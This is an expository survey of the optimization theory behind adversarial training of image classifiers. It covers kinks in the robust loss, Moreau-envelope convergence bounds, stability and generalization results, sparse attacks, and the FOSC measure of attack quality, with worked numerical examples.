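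Linear regression has similar kinks. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) also considers attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes. With two weights, these attacks produce kinks where the weights are equal in size. Training against several types of attack combines all their kinks. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) finds further kinks where the model fits a training example exactly, because the attacker can then raise the squared error equally well by pushing the prediction up or down.

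For nonlinear models, Kanai and colleagues follow a single local maximum as θ changes. Suppose the maximum is inside S and the loss there has downward curvature of at least c in every direction. When θ changes slightly, the maximum moves at most L/c times as far as θ does, so the loss at this maximum is locally smooth with constant β + L²/c. They prove a similar result for a maximum on the surface of a ball.

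Their proof doesn't cover the faces of a box, because the function that defines the box itself has kinks. φ can still be free of kinks when the attack ends on the box's boundary. For example, at a corner where every inward move lowers the loss at a nonzero rate, a slight change in θ doesn't move the maximum.

The term L²/c becomes large when the loss is nearly flat around its peak. If L is 1, reducing c from 1 to 0.1 raises the term from 1 to 10. Some defences deliberately flatten the loss over inputs, and Kanai and colleagues suggest this may make training harder. But the formula is an upper bound, and flattening the loss might also reduce L.

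They acknowledge a further limitation, that the loss may have several peaks. When a different peak becomes the highest, the worst perturbation jumps, even if S is a ball. Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggest that this may happen often.

### Do kinks prevent convergence?

Liu and colleagues also bound how often training encounters long gradients. They consider stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from randomly chosen examples, run for T steps with learning rate 1/(β√T). They assume that the estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance. For large T and any multiple γ of at least 2, their theorem states

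P(‖∇φ(θ_t)‖ > γεL) < 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4).

The published bound contains an algebra error. Rearranging the last inequality in the proof gives 4/(γ − 2)² instead, which is weaker.

| Gradient longer than | Published bound | Bound from the proof's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 2εL | 100% | none |
| 4εL | 33% | 100% |
| 10εL | 4.8% | 6.25% |

The proof also replaces the average length of the noisy gradient with the length of the true gradient. Noise increases the average length, so this replacement is reasonable only when the noise is small. Near a smooth stationary point, most of the noisy gradient's length may come from noise.

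Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no guarantee of reaching a stationary point, and that its gradients don't vanish. The first conclusion is a fair description of their theorem, but the second doesn't follow from it. The theorem limits how often gradients can be long, but doesn't show that any of them are. In the one-parameter example with ε = 0.6, their assumptions about the loss hold and 2εL is positive, but the gradient still tends to zero. They also say that the probability that the gradient exceeds a fixed length increases quadratically with ε, but the theorem shows only that the upper bound on this probability increases.

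With ε = 1.2, the gradients stay large even though θ remains close to the minimum, so large gradients don't prove that training has failed. It is better to check whether θ is close to a stationary point. Many convergence theorems measure this with the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the loss.

#### What the theory does guarantee

When φ is convex, kinks don't prevent convergence. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses a classical bound for stochastic gradient descent that doesn't require smoothness. Let D be the initial distance to the minimizer and G the maximum rate at which the loss changes with θ. With a learning rate of 1/√T, some iterate within the first T steps has an expected loss within (D² + G²)/√T of the minimum. Assuming φ is smooth wouldn't improve the 1/√T rate.

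In Khoury's regression problem, for example, the robust loss is convex despite its kinks when S is a ball. It has a single minimizer for all but one value of ε, and any reasonable algorithm finds that minimizer.

Neural networks lack this convexity, but the bound on gradient jumps still gives a weaker guarantee. Xiao and colleagues call a function approximately smooth if its gradient changes by at most a multiple of the distance moved plus a constant. For φ, the constant is the 2εL in Liu and colleagues' bound. The inequality that they derive for such functions implies that one exact gradient step with learning rate η changes φ by at most

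−η(1 − βη/2)‖∇φ‖² + 2εLη‖∇φ‖.

If η is small, this is negative whenever the gradient is longer than about 2εL, so the step lowers φ even if it crosses a kink. When the gradient is shorter, a step may raise φ, as happened near ties in the two-parameter example in the previous section.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on L, which is a worst case over all parameters and inputs and may be very large for a deep network. If it is, the guarantee might never apply during training.

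### Evidence from trained networks

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with radii ε up to 8/255, using ten-step PGD as the attack. They measured the length of the batch gradient during the first and last 2,000 updates. Early in training, networks with a larger ε had shorter gradients and were slower to leave their starting region. At the end, the gradient was almost zero in ordinary training and was longer for networks trained with a larger ε.

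The result for ordinary training suggests that ReLU kinks alone don't keep the gradient large, since ResNet-18 contains ReLUs. The larger gradients at larger ε are consistent with θ bouncing around a kink, but they could also come from badly fitted examples. A network that fits every training example has a small gradient on every batch. With a large ε, the loss fell less during training, so more examples remained badly fitted. The gradients on individual batches can then be large even if they cancel out over the whole training set. Measuring the gradient over the whole set would distinguish the two explanations.

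They also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These eigenvalues measure the curvature in the directions where the loss bends most sharply. The eigenvalues increased with ε, both with and without an adjustment for the overall size of the loss.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the worst perturbation changes abruptly. They moved a trained network's parameters the same distance in opposite directions, attacked both versions, and compared the perturbations. The perturbations stayed very similar and the robust error hardly changed along a random direction, but the perturbations became much less similar and the robust error rose steeply along the most sharply curved direction.

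This links sharp curvature to changes in the attack, as the theory predicts. But a perturbation that moves quickly and continuously would also look different at two separate points, so the experiment can't show that the perturbation jumps. In addition, the perturbations came from PGD, which may switch between peaks when the true maximum doesn't.

#### Enlarging the radius gradually

Liu and colleagues tried to make training easier by starting with ε = 0 and raising it gradually to its final value. On CIFAR-10, their linear schedule reached the full radius of 8/255 halfway through training and stayed there. The table below gives test errors without their additional step of combining several models. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

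| Network and data | Radius during training | Error without attack (%) | Error under the training attack (%) | Error under 100-step AutoPGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Constant | 1.56 | 8.58 | 15.18 |
| LeNet, MNIST | Linear increase | 1.06 | 6.69 | 13.91 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 28.25 | 56.22 | 58.18 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Linear increase | 23.56 | 56.09 | 57.74 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Constant | 18.62 | 55.00 | 57.26 |
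| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Linear increase | 18.55 | 53.46 | 55.69 |

Increasing ε gradually reduced the error in every row, but by very different amounts. Most of the gain was on unattacked images for VGG and on attacked images for ResNet-18. On MNIST, the schedule also made it possible to train very narrow networks that didn't train at all with a constant ε. Raising the learning rate gradually didn't bring similar benefits.

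The schedule can help only by bringing the parameters to a better place before ε reaches its final value. After that, φ is the same function as it would be without the schedule, with the same kinks. These gains therefore don't show that kinks near the end of training are the main problem. An early benefit is consistent with the small gradients at the start of training, and it would explain why the narrow networks improved so much.

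#### Smoothing the loss itself

Kanai and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, EntropySGD, which replaces the loss at θ with a kind of average over nearby parameters. They proved that the averaged loss is smooth on any bounded region, even if the original loss has kinks. On CIFAR-10, EntropySGD raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, from 48.0% to 49.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.1% to 59.1%.

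However, on CIFAR-10 EntropySGD lowered accuracy on attacked training images while raising it on test images. If its only benefit were minimizing φ more effectively, it would have fitted the training images better. At least some of the gain therefore came from less overfitting, meaning the network fitted the peculiarities of its training examples less closely.

### Kinks and accuracy on new data

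Overfitting may depend on kinks. One way to study this is to replace one training example, retrain, and measure how far the final parameters move. If they barely move, training is stable, and the loss on new data should be close to the training loss.

A smooth convex loss helps because small gradient steps never push two parameter vectors apart, whereas steps near a kink can. For example, with the loss |θ| and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves two runs from 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, increasing the distance between them from 0.02 to 0.18.

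Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) prove in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* that the attack's kinks alone can have this effect. For ordinary training on n examples with a smooth convex loss, the final parameters differ by at most a constant times ηT/n. The paper constructs a loss that is smooth and convex without an attack. With an attack, gradient descent on the robust loss adds a further difference of about η√T, until the total difference reaches a fixed limit. More data does not reduce this added term.

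A tiny learning rate and a huge number of steps can keep both terms small. Xing and colleagues give η = n^(−3/2) and T = n² as a theoretical choice but call it impractical. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, it would mean 2.5 billion steps with a learning rate of about 0.00000009.

Adding random noise to the parameters and inputs during training makes it unlikely that a step is computed close to a kink. This provably improves stability for several linear models.

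#### How the effect depends on the radius

The η√T term doesn't depend on ε, although adversarial training becomes ordinary training as ε shrinks to zero. Xiao and colleagues use approximate smoothness to put ε into the bound. For a convex loss and a small constant learning rate, the expected gap between the robust loss on new data and on training data is at most

G(2εL + 2G/n)ηT.

When ε = 0, this is the usual bound for ordinary training. A positive ε adds a term that grows with the number of steps and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

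Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate and five attack radii from 2 to 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. As predicted, test accuracy under attack fell faster with larger radii. Other explanations could predict this too, since a larger radius also makes the training task harder.

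An inexact attack makes the bounds worse. Let Δ be the largest distance between the attack's perturbation and an exact maximizer. Xing and colleagues' stability bound gains a term proportional to ΔηT, and Xiao and colleagues' bound has ε + Δ in place of ε. Because Δ can't exceed 2ε, even the weakest attack at most triples the term containing ε in the second bound. That bound is therefore of little use for estimating how much a stronger attack would help.

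*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) also uses approximate smoothness, applying it to groups of connected learners that train together. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead change the training algorithm, using a Moreau envelope to make it more stable.

### Sparse attacks

If larger jumps in the worst perturbation make training harder, sparse attacks should be especially hard to train against. A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Two such attacks can alter entirely different pixels, so their perturbations may be far apart.

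In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) derive a bound on gradient jumps that grows with the distance between the worst perturbations at two nearby parameter vectors. At the radii commonly used on CIFAR-10, this distance can be much larger for sparse attacks than for attacks that limit the size of the changes. They also find larger Hessian eigenvalues in a network trained against sparse attacks, even when the training attack could change only one pixel. Unlike the comparison networks, however, this one had suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a model resists the attack used in training but not stronger ones. The overfitting could have caused the sharp curvature instead of resulting from it.

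On CIFAR-10, training with a one-step sparse attack gave 0.0% accuracy against a strong attack that could change 20 pixels. Training with a 20-step attack gave 36.2%. Zhong and colleagues tried to improve one-step training by smoothing the loss in two ways:

- **Soft labels** spread some probability over the other classes instead of giving all of it to the correct one. In their theory, this lowers the bound on how fast the loss changes with θ but doesn't reduce the bound on gradient jumps.
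- **A trade-off loss** averages the loss on the attacked image with the loss on the original image. This reduces the bound on gradient jumps, because the original image doesn't change with θ.

The trade-off loss alone raised accuracy to only 2.6%. A method that uses soft labels and weights some examples more than others reached 29.3%. Combining both forms of smoothing with random noise on the training images gave 63.0% in 50 minutes. For comparison, 20-step training with a method that includes both forms of smoothing reached 61.7% in five and a half hours, or 65.5% with the same additions.

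The results support smoothing as a practical remedy, but they don't isolate gradient jumps as the cause of the problem. The trade-off loss, which reduces the bound on those jumps, helped least on its own. The bound is also loose. With no weight on the attacked image, the trade-off loss is the ordinary loss, which has no jumps under the paper's assumptions, yet the bound remains positive.

A stronger attack didn't remove the difficulty either. In a test where the training attack could change 40 pixels, 20-step training still led to catastrophic overfitting unless each attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network. Stopping early kept the gradients smaller but also weakened the attack, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of a smoother loss.

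## Does training converge when every attack comes close to the true maximum?

Yes, training converges up to an error that depends on the attack. If g is smooth in θ and every attack comes within τ of the maximum loss, training gets close to a nearly stationary point of φ. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) proves this without requiring g to be concave in δ, so the loss may have any number of peaks. The attacker can use any method to find the perturbation.

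### A lower bound from one attack

Suppose that g is smooth in θ with constant ℓ (called β in the previous section) for every fixed δ, and that at the current parameters θ the attack returns δ̂ with a value gap of at most τ. Let v be ∇_θ g(θ, δ̂), the gradient that training uses, and let θ′ be any other parameter vector. Then three inequalities hold.

1. φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ̂), because φ is a maximum over all perturbations and δ̂ is one of them.
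2. g(θ′, δ̂) ≥ g(θ, δ̂) + v · (θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖², because a smooth function can't fall below its tangent by more than this quadratic.
3. g(θ, δ̂) ≥ φ(θ) − τ, by the definition of the value gap.

Together they give

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) − τ + v · (θ′ − θ) − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

A single attack therefore gives a lower bound on the robust loss at every parameter vector. The bound is a downward-curving quadratic that is at most τ below φ at θ. The argument does not require v to be close to the gradient of φ, and the two may be very different.

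Smoothness in θ also makes φ weakly convex, meaning that φ becomes convex once we add a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖². Smoothness limits how sharply g can curve downward, so g(θ, δ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex in θ for each fixed δ. Maxima and averages of convex functions are convex, so φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex too.

Weak convexity allows kinked valleys like |θ| but not kinked peaks like −|θ|. At a stationary point of a weakly convex function, the slope is not negative in any direction. This rules out points where φ falls with nonzero slope on both sides, though a smooth maximum can still be stationary.

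### Why a step can raise the loss and still help

Rearranging the lower bound gives

v · (θ − θ′) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ′) − τ − (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

If the loss at θ′ is lower than at θ by more than τ + (ℓ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖², the right side is positive. A small enough step along −v then moves θ closer to θ′, whether or not it lowers φ.

In the two-parameter example, the step computed at δ = 1 moves θ from (0, 0) to (−η, −η/2) and raises φ by 0.75η. For every η below 0.8, the same step also moves θ closer to the better point (0, −1), where φ is −1/2, because the squared distance to that point changes from 1 to 1 − η + 1.25η².

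The robust loss can rise infinitely often even when every training step uses the exact worst perturbation. Feng and Paudice construct a dataset for logistic regression on which this happens for any constant learning rate. The dataset is a single point with one large coordinate and many coordinates smaller than the attack radius. The weights on the small coordinates swing back and forth across zero, where the robust loss has kinks. The loss still tends to zero. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the loss eventually stops rising.

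### The Moreau envelope

If φ can rise at any step, a proof of convergence needs another quantity that falls. The length of the gradient doesn't work, since it can stay large near a minimum where φ has a kink. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018) solved this problem for weakly convex functions in *Stochastic subgradient method converges at the rate O(k^(−1/4)) on weakly convex functions*. Researchers had known since the 1970s that the stochastic subgradient method approaches stationary points, but not how fast.

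Their proof follows the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ. With the amount of smoothing that Jin and colleagues use, it is

M(θ) = min of φ(θ′) + ℓ‖θ′ − θ‖² over all θ′.

The envelope at θ is thus the lowest robust loss available nearby, with a penalty for distance. Because φ is weakly convex, exactly one θ′ attains the minimum. Call it θ̂. The envelope is smooth, and its gradient is 2ℓ(θ − θ̂). If this gradient has length e, then

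- θ̂ is at distance e/(2ℓ) from θ,
- φ(θ̂) is no higher than φ(θ), and
- φ has a subgradient of length at most e at θ̂.

A small envelope gradient therefore means that θ is close to a nearly stationary point, although φ may be steep at θ itself. For example, if φ(θ) = |θ| and ℓ = 1, the envelope is θ² for θ between −1/2 and 1/2. At θ = 0.001, φ has slope 1, but the envelope has slope 0.002.

The previous section's logistic example with ε = 1.2, where θ cycles around a kinked minimum, behaves similarly. With a learning rate of 0.01, θ stays within about 0.011 of the minimum. ℓ is 1.21, so the envelope's gradient is at most 0.027, but the gradient of φ stays above 0.1.

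The envelope can also fall steadily while φ goes up and down. The table shows the training run from the two-parameter example, with η = 0.1 and the envelope computed for ℓ = 1.

| Step | θ | Robust loss φ | Envelope M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.03, 0) | 0.030 | −0.062 |
| 1 | (−0.07, −0.05) | 0.045 | −0.083 |
| 2 | (0.03, −0.10) | −0.020 | −0.112 |
| 3 | (−0.07, −0.15) | −0.005 | −0.133 |
| 4 | (0.03, −0.20) | −0.070 | −0.162 |

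Training doesn't require computing the envelope. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018), a longer paper by the same two researchers, interprets ordinary subgradient steps as approximate descent on the envelope.

### The convergence theorem

To see how much the envelope falls in one step, let θ̂ be the minimizer in the definition of M(θ), and let θ⁺ = θ − ηv be the parameters after the step. Since θ̂ is also a candidate in the definition of M(θ⁺),

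M(θ⁺) ≤ φ(θ̂) + ℓ‖θ⁺ − θ̂‖² = M(θ) − 2ηℓ v · (θ − θ̂) + η²ℓ‖v‖².

The lower bound from the attack, with θ′ = θ̂, gives

v · (θ − θ̂) ≥ φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) − τ − (ℓ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The function that θ̂ minimizes curves upward at least as much as a quadratic of curvature ℓ, so φ(θ) − φ(θ̂) is at least (3ℓ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖². Hence v · (θ − θ̂) is at least ℓ‖θ − θ̂‖² − τ, which equals ‖∇M(θ)‖²/(4ℓ) − τ. If no gradient v is longer than L, the result is

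M(θ⁺) ≤ M(θ) − (η/2)‖∇M(θ)‖² + 2ηℓτ + η²ℓL².

The envelope falls whenever ‖∇M(θ)‖² is larger than 4ℓτ + 2ηℓL². A smaller learning rate shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

Jin and colleagues run T + 1 steps with the constant learning rate η = γ/√(T + 1), where γ is any positive number, and then pick one of the visited parameter vectors at random. Adding up the inequality over all steps gives their theorem:

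E‖∇M‖² ≤ 2(M(θ₀) − min φ + ℓL²γ²) / (γ√(T + 1)) + 4ℓτ,

where θ₀ is the starting point and E is the average over the random pick. The first term shrinks like 1/√T. The second is the floor, which remains however long training runs.

With τ = 0, this is Davis and Drusvyatskiy's bound. Jin and colleagues say their proof mainly follows Davis and Drusvyatskiy's, with an extra term for the attack's error. Davis and Drusvyatskiy also allow gradients that are correct only on average, as when training draws random batches. The same extension works for inexact attacks because the proof uses only the average of v and its average squared length. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) gives a bound of the same form for an adversary that changes the data distribution. That bound has a floor of four times a smoothness constant times an error term, plus a sampling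 error that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

#### A worked case

If ℓ = 1 and τ = 0.01, the floor on the squared gradient is 0.04, so the bound on the gradient's typical length tends to 0.2. When the gradient has that length, some point within 0.1 of θ is nearly stationary, with a subgradient no longer than 0.2.

If L = 1 and M(θ₀) exceeds the minimum of φ by 1, the best choice of γ is 1 and the first term is 4/√(T + 1). After 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, this term is also 0.04. A million steps with a learning rate of 0.001 would reduce it to 0.004. After that, only a better attack could improve the guarantee much. As T grows, the bound on the gradient's length tends to 2√(ℓτ), so halving this limit requires a value gap four times smaller.

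Not every attack has to come close to the maximum, because the proof adds up the value gaps, so τ can be their average over training steps and examples. If the attack misses the maximum by 1 on one example in a hundred and is exact on the rest, the floor is the same as if it missed by 0.01 on all of them. If the attack improves during training so that the average gap tends to zero, the floor disappears.

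#### Can a better proof remove the floor?

No, as an example with one parameter and two possible perturbations, A and B, shows. Near θ = 0, let

g(θ, A) = −0.1θ − θ²/2,

g(θ, B) = −0.01 − θ²/2.

Both are smooth with constant 1, and we can bend them upward farther out so that φ has a minimum. At θ = 0, perturbation A is the worst, with loss 0. An attack that returns B has a value gap of 0.01. But the gradient at B is zero, so training stays at θ = 0, although moving to θ = 0.1 would lower the robust loss by 0.015. The minimizer θ̂ in the definition of the envelope is 0.1, so the envelope's gradient has length exactly 0.2. The constant 4 in the floor is therefore the best possible.

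This attack is unusually unhelpful for training. Many other attacks with the same value gap would give a useful gradient, so the floor is a worst case rather than a prediction.

### How large are the constants?

The envelope's gradient is never longer than L, so the theorem's floor is informative only when τ is below L²/(4ℓ).

Feng and Paudice trained several kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10 and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed. Their measurements give some idea of ℓ, which has to bound this curvature. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises and then hovers around 2/η. In adversarial training it also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend.

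With a learning rate of 0.01, 2/η is 200. If ℓ were that large, a gradient bound of 0.2 would require a value gap of 0.00005. The downward trend is encouraging, but ℓ has to hold for every perturbation and every parameter vector used in the proof, so it may be much larger than the sharpness along the training path.

L can be just as important. In the dataset where the robust loss keeps rising, the number of coordinates grows as T⁴, where T is the planned number of steps. The length of the robust loss's gradients can then grow as T², so the first term of the bound grows with T instead of shrinking.

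### What changes when the loss has kinks in θ?

The lower bound fails without smoothness in θ, as in the kinked-peak example from the section on Danskin's theorem,

g(θ, δ) = 1 − |δ − θ| − θ/2,

where φ(θ) = 1 − θ/2. If the attack stops just to the right of the peak, training moves θ the wrong way, however small the value gap.

The theorem applies again if we round off the peak by replacing |δ − θ| with √((δ − θ)² + r²). The loss is then smooth with constant 1/r, and the floor is 4τ/r. With r = 0.001 and τ = 0.01, the bound on the gradient's length is 6.3, which is useless because no gradient in this example is longer than 1.5. To bring the bound down to 0.2, the value gap τ would have to be 0.00001. A smooth activation function that closely approximates a ReLU therefore satisfies the theorem's assumption but may need extremely accurate attacks.

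#### Danskin's formula for subgradients

Danskin's formula has a generalization for functions with kinks. Pauwels (2021) discusses it in *Conservative parametric optimality and the ridge method for tame min-max problems*. Let ∂φ(θ) be the set of Clarke subgradients of φ, and ∂_θ g(θ, δ) the set of subgradients of g with δ held fixed. Then

∂φ(θ) ⊆ convex hull of ∂_θ g(θ, δ) over all δ in S*(θ).

The two sides are equal if g is regular. A function is regular at a point if its slope in every direction equals the largest dot product of that direction with a subgradient. The function |θ| is regular at zero, because its slope to the right is 1 and its largest subgradient is 1. But −max(θ, 0), which a ReLU network can contain, isn't regular there. Its slope to the right is −1, while its subgradients run from −1 to 0, so the largest product is 0.

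Without regularity, the right side can be far too large. In the example with the kinked peak, the only maximizer is δ = θ, and the subgradients with δ held fixed form the interval from −3/2 to 1/2. This interval contains zero, so every θ looks stationary even though φ has slope −1/2 everywhere.

Pauwels instead studies a formula that uses only the joint subgradients of g in θ and δ whose δ-part is zero. At the kinked peak, the joint gradients on the two sides are (1/2, −1) and (−3/2, 1). The only weighted average of these with a zero δ-part is the midpoint, (−1/2, 0), whose θ-part is the correct slope.

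The formula can still produce wrong values at isolated points. A simplified version of Pauwels's example is g(θ, δ) = −δ|θ| with δ between 0 and 1. The attacker can always choose δ = 0, so φ is zero everywhere. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximizer, and the formula can give a nonzero slope. At any other θ, δ = 0 is the only maximizer and the formula is right.

#### Pauwels's convergence result

Whether such errors do harm depends on how often they occur. Pauwels proves that they are rare enough if g is semialgebraic, which means that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. A ReLU network with a squared-error loss is in this class. The result also covers definable functions, a larger class that can include exponentials and logarithms, and therefore the usual classification losses. For all these functions, the formula gives the exact gradient of φ except on finitely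 many lower-dimensional surfaces. Even along a path that stays on those surfaces, adding up the changes the formula predicts gives the true change in φ.

Pauwels then analyses the ridge method, which repeats three operations:

1. Find an exact maximizer δ for the current θ.
2. Choose a joint subgradient of g at (θ, δ) whose δ-part is zero.
3. Step against its θ-part, with learning rates that tend to zero but have an infinite sum.

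If g is definable and θ stays in a bounded region, the robust loss converges. Every point that θ keeps returning to is stationary in the sense that some weighted average of the formula's values there is zero. This is slightly weaker than Clarke stationarity because the formula is occasionally wrong, but Pauwels notes that most runs approach Clarke stationary points.

The analysis requires no concavity in δ and no smoothness in either variable, but it gives no convergence rate and has no counterpart of τ. The kinked peak example, which is semialgebraic, shows that the exact maximizer matters. Common software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero at its kink, which happens to produce the correct gradient, −1/2, but only exactly at the peak.

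The standard training loop also omits the second operation. It differentiates with respect to θ alone and never checks whether the δ-part is zero.

Outside the definable class, even exact attacks may not be enough. Pauwels constructs a function g of two variables that changes at a bounded rate and whose maximum over δ is φ(θ) = θ for θ between 0 and 1. Training should therefore decrease θ, but the formula allows a slope of zero at each of these θ, so the ridge method can stay wherever it starts. The maximizer is unique for all but countably many θ, so ties don't explain the failure. Ordinary network losses are definable, so they can't behave like this.

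#### Measuring convergence without weak convexity

A convergence rate for nonsmooth losses requires a measure of progress that doesn't rely on the Moreau envelope. Shi and Luo (2026) point out in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that training ReLU networks can violate weak convexity, in which case the envelope may not be well defined. They instead use Goldstein stationarity, which counts a point as nearly stationary if some weighted average of the subgradients at points within distance r is close to zero. For example, θ = 0.001 is close to the minimum of |θ| and counts as nearly stationary with r = 0.01, because the slopes within that distance include both −1 and 1, whose average is zero.

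Shi and Luo use this idea in two criteria, one for φ and one for g. The criterion for g requires that some average have a small θ-part and that some average have a small δ-part. The two averages can differ, which makes this criterion too lenient for adversarial training. In the example with the kinked peak, every point with δ = θ satisfies it, although φ has slope −1/2 there. The criterion for φ correctly rejects these points.

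They also give algorithms, with convergence rates for both criteria, that use only values of the loss. For φ, even in the easier case where g is strongly concave in δ, the bound on the number of loss evaluations grows as the number of parameters to the power 3.5. For a network with ten million parameters, that factor alone is about 3 × 10²⁴. The results also require g to be concave in δ. Tapia-Riera, Castera and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Convergence of Proximal Algorithms for Weakly-convex Min-max Optimization*, need only one attack step per update but also assume strong concavity.

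### The value gap is unknown in practice

Jin and colleagues' theorem assumes an attack that is guaranteed to reach a loss within τ of the maximum, but PGD has no such guarantee. The loss PGD reaches is only a lower bound on the maximum, so calculating τ would also require an upper bound.

Running PGD for a fixed number of steps does not ensure that it comes equally close to the true maximum each time. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the number of steps AutoPGD needed to find its best result varied across 88 CIFAR-10 images, and that AutoAttack's default limit stopped most runs too early. Even 500 steps may not always have been enough. Training attacks, such as Mądry and colleagues' seven-step PGD, usually run for far fewer steps.

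The theorem still holds when an attack fails badly, but it then rules out very little. In the example from the first section, g(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)², FGSM stays at δ = 0 and leaves θ at 1. The value gap there is 1 and ℓ is 2, so the theorem allows an envelope gradient of up to 2.8. The actual value is 1.3, which satisfies the guarantee even though training makes no progress. At the attack's output, the loss and gradient are both zero, as they would be if training had succeeded.

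## How can one tell how close an attack has come to the worst case?

For most networks, one can show that an attack fell short of the worst case, but not that it came close. If a second attack reaches a higher loss on the same example, the value gap τ of the first is at least the difference. Showing that τ is small requires an upper bound U on the loss over the whole set S, which gives τ ≤ U − g(θ, δ̂). Running more attacks can't provide U, even if none of them finds a higher loss. Verification methods can, but they work best on small networks. FOSC takes much less computation, but it bounds τ only if the loss has a suitable shape.

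### Computing FOSC

Wang and colleagues define FOSC at the attack's endpoint δ̂ as

FOSC(δ̂) = max of (δ − δ̂) · ∇_δ g(θ, δ̂) over all δ in S.

The dot product is the predicted gain in loss from moving from δ̂ to δ. The definition follows the Frank–Wolfe gap, a stopping test from constrained optimization. The length of the gradient wouldn't work as a test, because the gradient at a maximizer on the edge of the box can be long and point outward.

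For the ε-box, a short formula gives the maximum. Write v for the gradient at δ̂. The term δ̂ · v doesn't depend on δ, so only δ · v needs maximizing, and each coordinate can be treated separately. The product δ_i v_i is largest when δ_i has size ε and the same sign as v_i, which gives ε|v_i|. Adding up the coordinates gives

FOSC(δ̂) = ε‖v‖₁ − δ̂ · v,

where ‖v‖₁, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates.

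For example, with ε = 0.1, gradient (3, −1) and perturbation (0.1, 0.05) on two pixels, the first term is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the second is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so FOSC is 0.15. All of it comes from the second pixel, because the first is already at its limit. The loss rises at rate 1 as the second pixel decreases, and that pixel can still move by 0.15, from 0.05 to −0.1. If the gradient stays the same, FOSC falls to 0 at (0.1, −0.1). On a curved loss the gradient changes along the way, so the actual gain in loss may differ from 0.15.

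Each coordinate contributes to FOSC the size of its slope times the distance it can still move uphill. FOSC is therefore zero exactly when every coordinate either has zero slope or has reached its uphill limit. If the loss is smooth and every coordinate has a nonzero slope and is at its uphill limit, the point is a local maximum. If the whole gradient is zero, the point may also be a minimum, a saddle point or part of a flat region.

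On real images, FOSC can stay positive even at the true maximum, because the formula includes gains from impossible changes, such as making a black pixel darker. To correct this, one can replace the limits −ε and ε with the range of changes possible for each pixel. For a pixel value x_i between 0 and 1, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives this range as max(−ε, −x_i) to min(ε, 1 − x_i).

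### FOSC and attack strength on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255, then ran the same attack on the test images. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with a lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher average loss, and both relationships were linear.

Over the steps of an attack on 20 images, FOSC fell toward 0, while the loss levelled off at very different values from image to image. This makes FOSC convenient for monitoring an attack, because its target is 0 for every image.

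But the grouped results compare different images, so the low-FOSC images may simply have been easier to fool. A more direct test would be to attack each image again with a much stronger method and check whether FOSC predicts how much the loss increases.

The researchers also varied the step size of the training attack. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 produced the most robust models. In the last epoch, these models' FOSC values were more concentrated near zero than those of the other models, although the loss distributions were almost identical. Wang and colleagues then used FOSC to schedule the strength of the training attack, and their convergence theorem also relies on it.

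FOSC is harder to compare between different stages of training. With the same attack settings, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues conclude that good adversarial examples are easier to find early in training. But FOSC scales with the input gradient. If that gradient grew during training, FOSC would have risen even with attacks that came equally close to the maximum each time.

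### When FOSC and the value gap disagree

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example in which FOSC can be zero far from the worst case: g(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)², with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1, the slope of g in δ is 2δ for positive δ and zero otherwise, so FOSC is 2δ(1 − δ) for positive δ and zero otherwise.

| δ | FOSC | Value gap | θ-gradient used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
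| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.9975 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.0975 | 1.805 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

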